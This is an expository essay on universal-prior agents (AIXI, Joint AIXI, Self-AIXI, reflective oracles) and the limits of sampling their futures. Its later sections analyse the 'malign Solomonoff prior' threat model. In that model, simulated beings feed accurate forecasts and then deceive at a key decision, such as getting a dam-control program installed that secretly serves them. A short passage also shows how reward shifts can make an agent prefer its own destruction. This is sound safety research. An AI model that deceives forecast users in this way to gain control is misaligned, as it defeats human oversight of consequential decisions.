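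The expert's probabilities explain why losing didn't deter the agent. When the expert pulls a lever, the odds that this lever is the best, rather than another given lever, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the lever then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of only 3. So an agent that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's doubles the odds in favour of a lever each time it pulls that lever and loses.

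Records of real decisions often leave out what the decision-makers knew. Most dams described in Wikipedia are still standing, partly because engineers examined the rock first and rejected bad sites. A joint model that has learned from these articles may predict that a dam will hold wherever the agent builds one, including on rock that nobody has examined. If the articles report what the engineers found, the problem mostly goes away. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same predictions once the observations reveal what the expert knew.

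More rounds of the expert's play don't help, since they are only more cases of a win following a press. We can't even tell from the record whether the correction is appropriate. The record would look the same if a machine set the coin after each press to match the button, and then the agent really would win every time. To evaluate an intervention, we have to know whether the coin or the press came first.

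AIXI treats its own actions as interventions because they are inputs to its environment programs. It can still mispredict the coin if it has read the expert's record, since a program in which anyone who presses wins fits that record and may well be short. Losing one round is enough to rule this program out, but a similar mistake with a dam could do serious damage.

Ortega and colleagues described a way to train a network to treat its actions as interventions. The network predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who can see the coin, reveals the right action, and the network's prediction is scored against it. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the network has created. Ortega and colleagues regarded training from recordings alone as an open problem.

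### Updating only on the world's responses

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, applies the same correction to a universal prior. Each program p in the mixture generates complete histories. After each step, the agent multiplies the program's weight by the probability it gave to the latest observation, and ignores the probability it gave to the action:

weight of p after t steps ∝ w(p) × Π ν_p(o_k | earlier history, a_k), for k = 1 to t,

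where w(p) is the prior weight and ν_p stands for the program's probabilities. To act, the agent draws a program from these weights and does what that program would do next. It doesn't need a reward, because it simply continues the patterns in its experience.

For this agent, the earlier advice to keep one program for a whole sampled future applies only to the world's part. Each of the agent's actions needs a newly drawn program, from weights that take account of the observations sampled so far. Suppose that one program describes a game in which the coin shows heads and the player presses L, and an equally weighted program describes a game with tails and R. If one draw determines both the coin and the press, every sampled future contains a win. With a separate draw for the first press, the two programs agree half the time, so half of the samples show a win on that press.

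However, the correction only affects how programs are weighed against each other. A single program can flip the coin itself and show it to a simulated player. If this program describes only the presses and the results, it predicts a win after any press, and treating the press as an intervention doesn't change that prediction. Ortega points out that interventions make a difference only in a mixture. Again, the agent has to lose a round before it can rule out such a program.

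Ortega also proves a bound on the agent's actions. The history contains slots that either the world or the agent may fill, as when a worksheet prints the answers to some exercises and leaves others blank. A random draw decides who fills each slot, and the agent doesn't learn the result before it has settled on an answer. Its probabilities for each blank may differ from those with which the world would have filled it. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, the expected total over all blanks satisfies

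Σ E[divergence] ≤ r × (−ln w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true process and r is the highest odds that a slot falls to the agent. If the weight is 2^(−1000) and each slot is equally likely to go to either side, the limit is about 693. If the agent fills nine slots in ten, it is about 6,240.

This covers only the agent's choice of actions. It also assumes that, given the history, whether an answer appears in print doesn't depend on what the answer is. An archive of engineering decisions may well violate that assumption, since firms might publish their successes and not report the sites they misjudged.

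### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that most people had assumed an agent would fail if it used an unmodified joint model to maximise its reward, but that nobody seemed to have analysed this in detail. Their Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's original prior to the alternating sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. It predicts the next percept from everything before it, including the latest action, and plans with these predictions as AIXI does.

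A program's weight now depends on how well it predicted the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would consider the best news to learn it had taken, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. In the coin game, pressing L is excellent news if the agent has only the expert's record to go on.

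No program in the joint mixture generates the agent's own actions correctly. A computer can approximate each hypothesis's probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise. But AIXI chooses the action with the largest expected reward, and it calculates expected rewards from ratios whose estimates can rise or fall. If two expected rewards are close, the order of their estimates may still change however long the computer has been running. AIXI's choices are therefore harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, and the usual error bound doesn't apply because it depends on the complexity of a true hypothesis, which the class doesn't contain. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

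Their negative results concern one of the simplest environments possible, which echoes every bit that the agent sends:

- There is an infinite sequence of actions and echoes along which the joint model's probability for the correct echo doesn't converge to 1. This comes from earlier work by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane.
- For some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint model gives to the whole run of correct echoes goes to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture contains the echo program, so its probability for the same run stays above a fixed positive number.
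- Consequently, no constant c > 0 guarantees that the joint model gives every percept sequence at least c times the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. The error bounds for AIXI depend on a guarantee of this kind.

Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the guarantee also fails in the other direction, so that AIXI's mixture sometimes does much worse than the joint model.

No computer could produce these bad action sequences. If one could, a program in the mixture would print the actions together with their echoes, and the joint model would learn to predict them. Joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it might conceivably choose such a sequence, but nobody knows whether it does.

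The positive results require rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one. If some bits in a sequence follow a computable rule, and a program can tell which ones, the rescaled model's probability for the correct value approaches 1 at those positions, even if an adversary chooses all the other bits. So in any deterministic environment from AIXI's class, the rescaled joint model learns to predict the next percept whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, such as the coin game, but the question is open.

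In an aside, they mention a mixture that may be more useful for sampling. It converts each joint program into an environment program by keeping only its predictions of percepts, then mixes the results. As with Ortega's agent, only percepts change the weights. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every percept sequence at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or the joint model does.

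### Agents with a model of their own policy

Sampling AIXI's own future requires a complete look-ahead for each action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead. In addition to the usual mixture of environments, it has a mixture of policies. Each policy gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what the agent did.

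At each step, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of every available action, assuming the policy mixture will choose all later actions. It takes the best one and adds it to the history, which the policy mixture learns from.

In the three-program example, suppose that Self-AIXI looks two steps ahead and its policy mixture gives L a probability of 90 percent after any history. Its expected total reward is about 1.69 for pressing L now and 1.40 for pressing R. The corresponding values for AIXI were slightly higher, at 12/7 (about 1.71) and 10/7 (about 1.43), because AIXI assumes that its second press will be the best one available. Both agents press L, and each press raises the probability that Self-AIXI assigns to pressing L again.

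If Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the policies in its mixture, its expected error in predicting its later actions goes to zero, even for whole futures. Someone can then sample the agent's behaviour by drawing an environment and a policy and letting them interact, without any look-ahead. Catt and colleagues also prove that, under a further condition, the reward Self-AIXI expects from its own policy approaches the most that any policy could earn according to its mixture of environments. They conjecture that this condition holds but haven't proved it. Roughly, it requires that one unusual action not multiply the agent's expected shortfall by more than a certain factor, which is about 1.11 when the discount factor is 0.9.

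Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI in the true environment only if the forecasts for AIXI's policy also become accurate along the history that Self-AIXI produces. They may not, because an agent may never correct its forecasts for a policy it doesn't follow. Another theorem shows that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in classes of environments where some policy can learn to do so, but the theorem relies on an assumption about the self-model that Catt and colleagues haven't yet shown to hold in any interesting case.

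It isn't easy to include the agent's own policy in the mixture either. Adding it with some weight changes the mixture's predictions, and therefore the policy being added.

Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rule.

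Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used such an oracle to define a reflective version of AIXI. Both the agent and its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, so the agent can be part of its own hypotheses and no longer has to treat its actions as the work of an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They add that a suitable oracle is limit-computable, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would reason about improving itself.

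### When the world contains copies of the agent

Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. When it presses L, it therefore updates its beliefs about its own policy but not about the coin. This is correct in the coin game but may be wrong if the environment contains other agents that run the same program.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deliberately drops the assumption that an agent's policy is independent of its environment. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", programs that generate the agent's behaviour along with everything else. A universal prior favours universes whose inhabitants resemble each other, because such universes have shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes a million bits, describing two copies of it takes only slightly more, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes two million.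 The paper proves that such a prior always leads to some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment.

The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives nothing. If an agent expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. If it holds the copy's choice fixed, as causal decision theory requires, defecting earns more whatever the copy does.

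The theory requires a prior that gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent, a condition called a grain of truth. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that meets this condition and still includes every computable universe. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth along its history, including those about other agents that are predicting it. Its behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

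I think this only appears to contradict the coin example, because the two cases differ in where the action comes from. The expert's press depended on the coin but the agent's doesn't, so it is a mistake to treat the agent's press as if it were the expert's. The two copies' choices do depend on the same program. A joint model can represent both situations, but to tell them apart it needs some history of the agent's own actions, not just a record of other people's.

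Which of the two calculations to use depends on the question. Suppose a government uses the same agent in fifty valleys. If the agent decides to build a dam in one valley, its copies probably decide to build dams in many of the others, and the price of cement goes up. A forecast that treats the decision as an intervention changes the decision in that valley but not in the other forty-nine. This correctly describes the effect of one dam, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use the agent at all, because that choice sets the policy for all fifty valleys at once.

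### The anvil

All of these agents forecast actions, but none of the forecasts so far has included what happens to the machine that chooses those actions. MIRI researchers liked to illustrate this with a story about a robot that runs AIXI. The robot does so well at science that people let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

AIXI's environment programs don't identify any computer inside the simulated world as the place where the agent's thinking happens. AIXI can't find this out by examining its hardware either. Its hypotheses are programs and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them contains an exact copy of it. The critics argued that AIXI would expect its experiences to continue after an anvil had crushed its computer. They thought adding programs that stop wouldn't help much, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and an agent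 that is still running has never seen it carried out.

AIXI's defenders replied that it doesn't need a concept of death, because the prospect of endless black images with the lowest possible reward would deter it just as well, and many programs predict such a future. If the agent hasn't yet learned that falling anvils are dangerous, it may drop one on itself, but so may any learner, including a child. Its trainers could punish it early on for taking smaller risks. One commenter pointed out that AIXI's camera and motors obey ordinary computable physics, so an agent that knows physics and has seen itself in a mirror can work out what an anvil would do to them.

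I find this reply mostly convincing for the percepts. A program that simulates the room and takes its percepts from the simulated camera will predict darkness or noise after the camera breaks, without needing a special clause for that case. The agent can learn about such damage by watching other cameras break. The defenders also noted that if damage made the right arm move in place of the left, AIXI would be in another computable environment, which it could learn about.

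The actions are harder to handle. In the same discussion, the commenter imagined a laser that cuts the agent's computer in half. The program simulates the cut correctly, but the agent's next action still arrives from outside the simulation and sets the voltage on the output wire, even though nothing in the simulated world is left to produce it.

A future sampled from one program could show a fire destroying the server room where the agent runs, followed by a year of emails from the agent. Another program might ignore all the agent's actions after the fire. Both programs fit the history perfectly if the agent's own computer has never burned and it has only read about fires that destroyed other computers, so their relative weights depend on their lengths. A joint program has an advantage here because it generates the actions itself and can stop generating them when the computer is destroyed.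 It loses this advantage if someone forces it to continue with a fixed plan.

Smaller faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the memory that holds AIXI's predictor, lead to the same problem. The critics argued that AIXI wouldn't pay a penny to prevent this, because it assumes it will go on choosing actions as AIXI does. Samples of AIXI left to itself are based on the same assumption, so they show what a faultless machine would do. Predicting a real robot would require adding the faults separately.

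### Reading missing probability as death

In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the probability missing from AIXI's mixture as the agent's chance of death. Ortega's later construction similarly turns this missing probability into an explicit outcome called "stop".

If death brings no further reward, the zero point of the reward scale can affect the agent's choices. An agent that can earn 0.4 per step for ten steps expects a total of 4 from staying alive and 0 from letting the anvil destroy it. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it expects −6 from staying alive and still 0 from the anvil, so it prefers the anvil. The subtraction would not change the choices of an agent that couldn't die. The probabilities for a fixed plan don't depend on the reward scale, but samples of what the agent will do when it chooses its own actions can change completely.

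The estimates also have a bias that the agent can't correct by living longer. Each step it survives rules out the programs that would have stopped by then, so it never gets evidence in favour of stopping. A program that stops only when an anvil lands on the agent remains untested. If that program is 15 bits longer than one that carries on regardless, and these are the only two candidates, about one sample in 33,000 will break off when the anvil lands. This would badly mislead anyone who reads the samples literally. However, the reader can also treat samples that go dark as a warning, and these may be much more common, since the agent has seen other cameras break.

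Rescaling the probabilities, which allowed the joint model to learn the echo, also removes all the breaks. Someone who samples from a joint model may therefore have to choose between forecasts with a proven guarantee and forecasts that can show the agent's death.

### Effects that bypass the action channel

A computer also affects the world just by running. One that draws 50 megawatts uses 438 gigawatt-hours in a year, nearly all of which becomes heat. If its cooling water flows into a river, it may harm the fish even if the agent takes no action that concerns the river.

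AIXI can learn that the river is warm. It could even work out that its own computer is heating the water, by seeing its own shadow or finding its specifications. Its samples for the river may then be quite accurate. But the computer runs just as hot while the agent considers doing nothing, so the fish die under every plan, and comparing plans won't reveal that the agent killed them. One would have to compare the agent switched on with the agent switched off, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, and "off" isn't normally one of the actions that AIXI's programs accept as input.

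Heat that varies with the agent's calculations is harder to predict. If difficult decisions take more power, someone watching the electricity meter can tell when the agent is making one and may raise a price in response. The meter reading depends on the calculation as well as the resulting action. AIXI's programs can learn a statistical rule for the meter, but they can't reproduce the calculation behind it.

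A model that covered all of this would have to put the agent entirely inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just some bits in the memory of the machine that computes its environment. The environment can heat, damage or overwrite these bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of an agent inside its world, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The model also has no separate input for actions, so to predict what would happen if the agent built the dam, someone would have to find the bits in the simulated memory that determine whether it does, and change them.

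## Hypotheses that could manipulate the forecast

The dogmatic prior misleads an agent only because somebody designed a universal machine for that purpose. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that ordinary universal machines might have a similar weakness. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that their actions affect the forecasts of people elsewhere who use the universal prior. If they cared about what those people decide, they might supply accurate forecasts for years and then a false one when it matters. Christiano therefore called the prior "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument in detail.

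### From a short program to a false forecast

A program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it runs, so a program of a few hundred bits can simulate billions of years of history before it prints its first symbol without losing any weight. Xu mentions versions of the Game of Life that take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He guesses that a starting pattern in a square of 8 × 8 cells, or 64 bits, could eventually give rise to intelligent life. He adds a rule for which cell to print and when, and gets a total of about 16 bytes, though he would accept anything from 10 to 1,000. Nobody has found such a pattern. His closest evidence is a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game.

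If intelligent beings in such a universe studied its physics, they might discover that a short program generates it. A rule in that program determines which part of the universe becomes the output. Xu gives the example of a program in the mixture that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what this program prints by moving iron. The program has very little weight because its rule for choosing the output is long, but beings who wanted influence would look for places that a short rule picks out.

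They would also have to decide what to write there. Xu expects them to look for civilisations that use the universal prior for important decisions, preferably on a machine that gives their own universe a short description. They would reproduce the data that one such civilisation has received, correctly predict the data that follows, and deviate when that civilisation faces the decision they care about.

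The program contains only the laws and starting pattern of a universe and a rule for reading it. The beings' decision to deviate follows from the laws and the pattern, so it doesn't make the program longer, as a special clause for one action would.

Xu uses an analogy to explain how simulating a different universe could be the shortest way to predict ours. In an imaginary programming language, every letter of a command has to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any long program is then to put it in quotes and use a single command that runs the quoted text as ordinary code. Any safety features of the outer language no longer apply to the quoted program.

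### Counting the bits

Whether such a program matters depends on its length relative to that of the intended program, which simulates our universe and reads the agent's actual input. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

| What the program has to specify | Intended program | Program with manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of a universe | 500 bits | 700 bits |
| Where to read the output | 400 bits | 130 bits |
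| That the beings there attempt this | – | 20 bits |
| That they copy this user's data | – | 40 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 890 bits |

If the beings attempt this in only one such universe in a million, it takes about 20 more bits to pick out a universe where they do. If they divide their efforts among a trillion users, each user's data get a trillionth of the weight, which costs 40 bits. (Both programs also need a rule for where the agent's actions enter the simulated universe, which the table leaves out.)

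As long as both programs fit the history, the manipulators' program, which is 10 bits shorter, has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the intended one. About 99.9 percent of the samples from these two would therefore come from the manipulators' universe. But if the beings served 10^18 users instead of a trillion, singling out one user would take 60 bits instead of 40, and the intended program would have 1,024 times the weight of the manipulators' program.

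The manipulators save the most bits in specifying where to read the data. The intended program has to locate the agent's camera, while the manipulators can write the data wherever a short rule will find it, such as in the highest-energy events in their universe, or in many places at once. They also work out which decisions are important, so the program doesn't have to define importance. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Under those guesses, manipulators who ignore all the other cases save 30 to 40 bits.

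Xu also estimates that the data showing that someone is using the universal prior for an important decision, on a particular machine, would come to at least a million bytes, far more than the 1,000 bytes for a universe. This suggests that such a program could be quite elaborate and still be much shorter than the data, but not that it would be shorter than the intended program, which may also need far less than a million bytes.

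In a public exchange with Christiano, one critic tried to put numbers on the manipulators' side:

- 18 bits for intelligent beings to emerge
- 18 bits for the output not to have started before they do
- 40 bits for them to guess correctly how it is read
- 15 bits for them to decide to copy important data
- 5 bits for them to deviate later

The total is 96 bits, which the critic compared with 30 bits for a program that selects important data directly, with no beings to falsify them. Both programs need the same further bits to single out the user, so those bits cancel. On these figures the harmless program is favored by 66 bits, or nearly 10^20 to 1. Christiano expected the opposite, because for any rule that finds important data he could think of a simpler rule that finds something the beings could write. The critic's range for the 40-bit item alone ran from 18 to 150 bits, a factor of more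 than 10^39 in weight, and nobody knows how to narrow such ranges. A reviewer of Xu's essay complained that both the argument and the usual objections leave out the number of such universes for each user they might target.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which the other universe has the same laws of physics as ours but different starting conditions. Specifying the laws takes the same number of bits for both universes, so it doesn't affect their relative weight. Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our planet, each with hidden devices that can intervene. Singling out one of the trillion copies takes 40 bits, so all of them together get only about as much weight as a single copy that needs no such bits.

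Wyeth had assumed that the intended program would easily outweigh the manipulators' program, because the manipulators also have to point to our planet. He changed his mind because the mixture doesn't assume that its predictor runs on a computer somebody built. It equally allows for data from the inside of a star. The intended program therefore needs extra bits to locate an intelligent user, while manipulators who care only about decision-makers can leave out many of those bits. Wyeth could not tell whether this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to specify the other universe's laws.

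### What the samples would look like

Xu expects such beings to care about decisions such as which program people run next, since that program could serve the beings' aims. Suppose the government is choosing between two programs to control all its dams. Program A is safe, and program B would secretly serve the beings. With the weights in the table, nearly all the sampled versions of Wikipedia would show ten quiet years under B and severe floods under A.

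As with the dogmatic prior, testing the agent on past data would not reveal this. The government would have to draw about 710 samples for an even chance of seeing one from the intended program, and would probably take that sample for an outlier. If it installs B, the next percepts may well refute the false forecast for B, but B will already be in control. The government would get no evidence against the false forecast for A, because it did not install A.

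Inspecting the program behind a sample could help if the program's laws are plainly not ours. A reader who finds the rules of the Game of Life in a program meant to predict a river has good reason to be suspicious. In Wei Dai's version, however, the program uses our own physics and differs from the intended program only in its starting conditions and in where the output is read. The intention to deceive exists only in the minds of beings who appear late in the simulation, so the reader would have to run the program for an enormous time, find those beings in its memory and understand their plans. Rejecting every program one can't understand would probably reject the intended program as well.

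### How many false forecasts the error bound allows

Solomonoff's error bound limits the manipulators. Another reviewer of Xu's essay pointed out that beings who use their forecasts for anything other than accuracy must eventually lose their influence.

The restriction is quite tight in the example. The intended program has 1/1,025 of the posterior, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to all the percepts that follow have a product of at least 1/1,025. One forecast that gives the truth odds of 1 to 1,024 therefore uses up the 10-bit lead, as do ten forecasts that give only even odds to an outcome that is certain to happen.

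But the bound limits the size of the errors, not the harm they do, and one false forecast about who controls the dams may be enough to do serious harm. A reply to the reviewer pointed out that manipulators can also save their deviations for important decisions that get no feedback, where the bound gives no protection. The reviewer largely agreed, and added that the important question is whether people can tell which answer is right in every kind of case the manipulators can recognise. If so, people can supply such cases in advance.

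The reviewer also noted that the bound assumes a computable world. The bound no longer applies if people react to the forecasts, because later events then depend on the universal prior, which is not computable.

Wyeth gives a different reason to expect the danger to fade. A simulation in which someone intervenes at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 can be described in under 10 bits. Each time such a moment passes without an intervention, the history rules out some of the simulations. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and that the remaining simulations would still matter most around important decisions.

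### Whether the beings could do their part

The universal prior is not computable, but the manipulators live in computable universes. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist concludes that the manipulators cannot simulate anyone who really uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a computable substitute, but then it isn't clear that influence over the substitute carries over to the universal prior. Simulating the user would also be too slow, because the user's calculation includes the manipulators' own universe, so a full simulation would contain a slower simulation of the manipulators. That inner simulation could never catch up with the present, and by the time the manipulators learned what the user reads, that event would be in their own past.

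A commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts without simulating it. That seems right for crude influence. But to reproduce a particular user's data bit by bit, the beings need to know that user's history in great detail, which general knowledge doesn't provide.

The manipulators also can't see their own output. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally long one prints a 0, and nothing in the simulated universe reveals which one is running. Christiano answered that the intended program has the same problem. Only a fraction of the programs that simulate our universe read the camera correctly, and the manipulators only need to do better than that fraction. They can also write in many places at once and ignore the places they can't control.

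Manipulators with different aims might cancel each other out. Xu doubts this, because a single simple universe may have most of the weight for any given decision. If a hundred universes are equally simple, their inhabitants could bargain, or each universe could act with a probability of 1 percent, a penalty of only about 7 bits. Wyeth thinks such coordination may be difficult, because the beings in one computable universe may be unable to reason about all the others. His other conditions for manipulation are also demanding. Life has to evolve early enough that the time at which output is read doesn't take too many bits to describe, and the beings have to care a great deal about universes they will never visit, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake.

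Xu suggests making manipulation harder by letting precise details of our history determine which universal machine we use. Beings who couldn't predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bit advantage they get from concentrating on suitable machines. This works only if simulating the history takes a lot of computation in every universe with enough weight to matter.

### Whether the universal prior is to blame

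Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without referring to programs or their lengths. In the example, humanity asks an honest forecasting system whether in ten years its president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having surrendered to them. On the ordinary evidence, war is the better choice. But the system reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because somebody may be running millions of simulations of this moment that need little compute, to influence systems like it. It expects the simulators to have values closer to the aliens' than to ours and to reward surrender, so it forecasts that the president will approve of surrender.

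A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would bother to simulate him in such detail. The system agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed. So the system and the farmer can reason equally well and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation.

A third reviewer of Xu's essay also thought that the problem doesn't require the universal prior and can affect any capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses must explain its own inputs, not just the world. Without the table's rows for where to read the output, the intended program would take 500 bits and the other 760. Someone doubted in reply that this would be enough, since manipulators could still gain from concentrating on important users.

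Xu, Matolcsi and Wyeth all doubt that any of this matters much in practice. Xu and Wyeth point out that real systems could at best approximate the universal prior, but this reassurance would not apply to sampling from the exact prior.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated copies of a decision for each real one, but a million times as much depends on the real one as on each copy. The probability of being in a simulation is 99.9 percent, yet the simulations account for only 0.1 percent of the stakes, so it makes sense to act as if the decision were real. Sampled futures are weighted by probability. To correct the weights, someone would have to find out which of the programs that produced the samples are simulations run by somebody else, and how much depends on the decision in each.

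## What no computable approximation can do

All of this assumes that somebody can draw futures from the exact universal prior. The prior weighs programs by how often coin flips would produce them, as in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, so the obvious method is to flip coins and feed the results to the universal machine along with the agent's past actions. If a percept differs from the history, we abandon the run and start again. The first run that reproduces the whole history is a draw from the posterior. If it continues under the proposed plan, its output is a sampled future.

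In the three-program example, the programs have a total weight of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 7/32, so this takes about 4.6 runs on average. A history with 1,000 bits of information has a prior probability of around 2^(−1000) and needs about 10^301 runs. The Hutter Prize record compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 886 million bits. Unless a much shorter program prints that text, the number of runs needed to reproduce it has about 267 million digits.

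### Runs that never finish

Waiting indefinitely wouldn't be enough either. A run may print the first half of the history and then keep computing without printing anything. It may print the next percept in a minute or never, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine which.

Suppose run 17 has printed the whole history, runs 3 and 9 have neither printed it nor failed, and all the other earlier runs have failed. An exact sample must come from the earliest-started run that succeeds. Taking run 17 because it finished printing the history first would favor fast programs over slow ones of the same length. But if runs 3 and 9 never print anything more, waiting for them will take forever.

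We can still keep a provisional answer, which today is run 17. If run 9 finishes tomorrow, the answer changes to run 9, and if run 3 finishes next year, it changes to run 3. The answer can change at most twice, so it will eventually be right, but we can't generally tell when. A quantity that a program can find this way is called limit-computable.

The sampled future has the same problem, because the chosen run may stop producing output after reproducing the history. Nobody watching the run can be sure whether its output has stopped for good, which may represent the agent's death, or is just slow.

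### Levels of incomputability

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far the prior and its predictions are from being computable, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI's choices.

| Quantity | What a computer can do |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a history | Approach it from below, without knowing how close it is |
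| Probability of a continuation, given the history | Find it in the limit, with estimates that may err in either direction |
| The same, rescaled at each step to sum to one | Find it in the limit |
| The same, without any program that ever stops | On some universal machines, not even find it in the limit |
| An action within a fixed margin of AIXI's best | Find it in the limit |
| AIXI's exactly best action | Find it in the limit with the help of a halting oracle, which tells whether any given program finishes |

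A computer approaches the prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−n) whenever an n-bit program finishes printing the history. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the computation runs.

The third and fourth rows show the two ways to correct for programs that stop. Rescaling is much easier than removing every program that ever stops, because removal requires knowing which programs will go on printing forever.

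AIXI's best action is hard to find because two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. If their expected rewards differ, the estimates eventually show it, but no amount of computation can confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter therefore settle for an action whose expected reward is within a fixed margin of the best, or within a margin that shrinks over time. That is good enough for collecting reward but may not be for sampling what AIXI will do when left to itself, because building a dam and moving two villages could earn almost the same reward and have very different effects on the valley.

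The bottom two rows also depend on a correction to AIXI's definition. With an infinite horizon, Hutter's original formula counts only the rewards in futures that never end. The corrected formula counts every reward the agent receives. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops. The other gives a tiny reward and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the original formula chooses the tiny reward, while an agent using the corrected formula chooses the larger one.

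No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. Suppose a computer could run AIXI's policy. Then some computable environment runs the same policy, gives no reward while the agent follows it, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment has some weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns from receiving no reward there, and the value it expects from its policy eventually falls below w. But departing from the policy is worth at least w, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

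### What a provisional forecast is worth

Leike and Hutter call a limit computation an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any moment and read off a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that takes.

In the three-program example, the forecast for percept 1 after R was 4/7 once the agent had pressed L three times. Suppose there is also a 2-bit program that has printed nothing since the first percept. Its weight is 1/4, more than the other three together. If it eventually prints the rest of the history and then returns 0 after R, the forecast falls to 4/15. If it returns 1, the forecast rises to 12/15. If it never prints anything more, 4/7 is correct. From what has been computed so far, we can conclude only that the forecast lies between 27 and 80 percent.

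A longer history makes this much worse. The programs known to fit a 1,000-bit history have a combined weight of about 2^(−1000), so a single silent 900-bit program could outweigh them by 2^100 to 1, and the range would then run from almost 0 to almost 1. It may be an excellent bet that most programs that have been silent for a long time will stay silent, but Solomonoff's error bound doesn't cover that bet.

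Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that anyone who uses such approximations has to decide in each round when to stop computing. If a computer can carry out the stopping rule, the result is a computable predictor, and no computable predictor has the universal guarantee. If no computer can, the method isn't within practical reach. A plan to double the computing time every year falls under the first case, because the whole schedule is one computable rule.

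### AIXItl and the Speed Prior

Hutter designed a computable version of his agent, called AIXItl, with a limit l on the length of programs and a limit t on their running time per step. Its candidates are programs that take the history and return an action together with a number, the reward they claim they will earn from then on. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before acting, it goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length and looks for proofs that a program never claims more than its expected reward under AIXI's mixture.
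2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l.
3. At each step it runs all of them for up to t computation steps, and takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Within these limits, no other program with a short enough proof has a higher claimed reward. AIXItl excludes every program that would do well but has no such proof. It is also far from practical, since each action takes around 10^39 computation steps with l = 100 bits and t = one billion.

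One claim in the 2012 discussion was that AIXItl, unlike AIXI, offers no futures to sample. This correctly describes the algorithm. A candidate returns an action and a number, and does not have to predict a percept. It may simulate the world internally, but to sample futures from that simulation, somebody would first have to find it in the candidate's memory.

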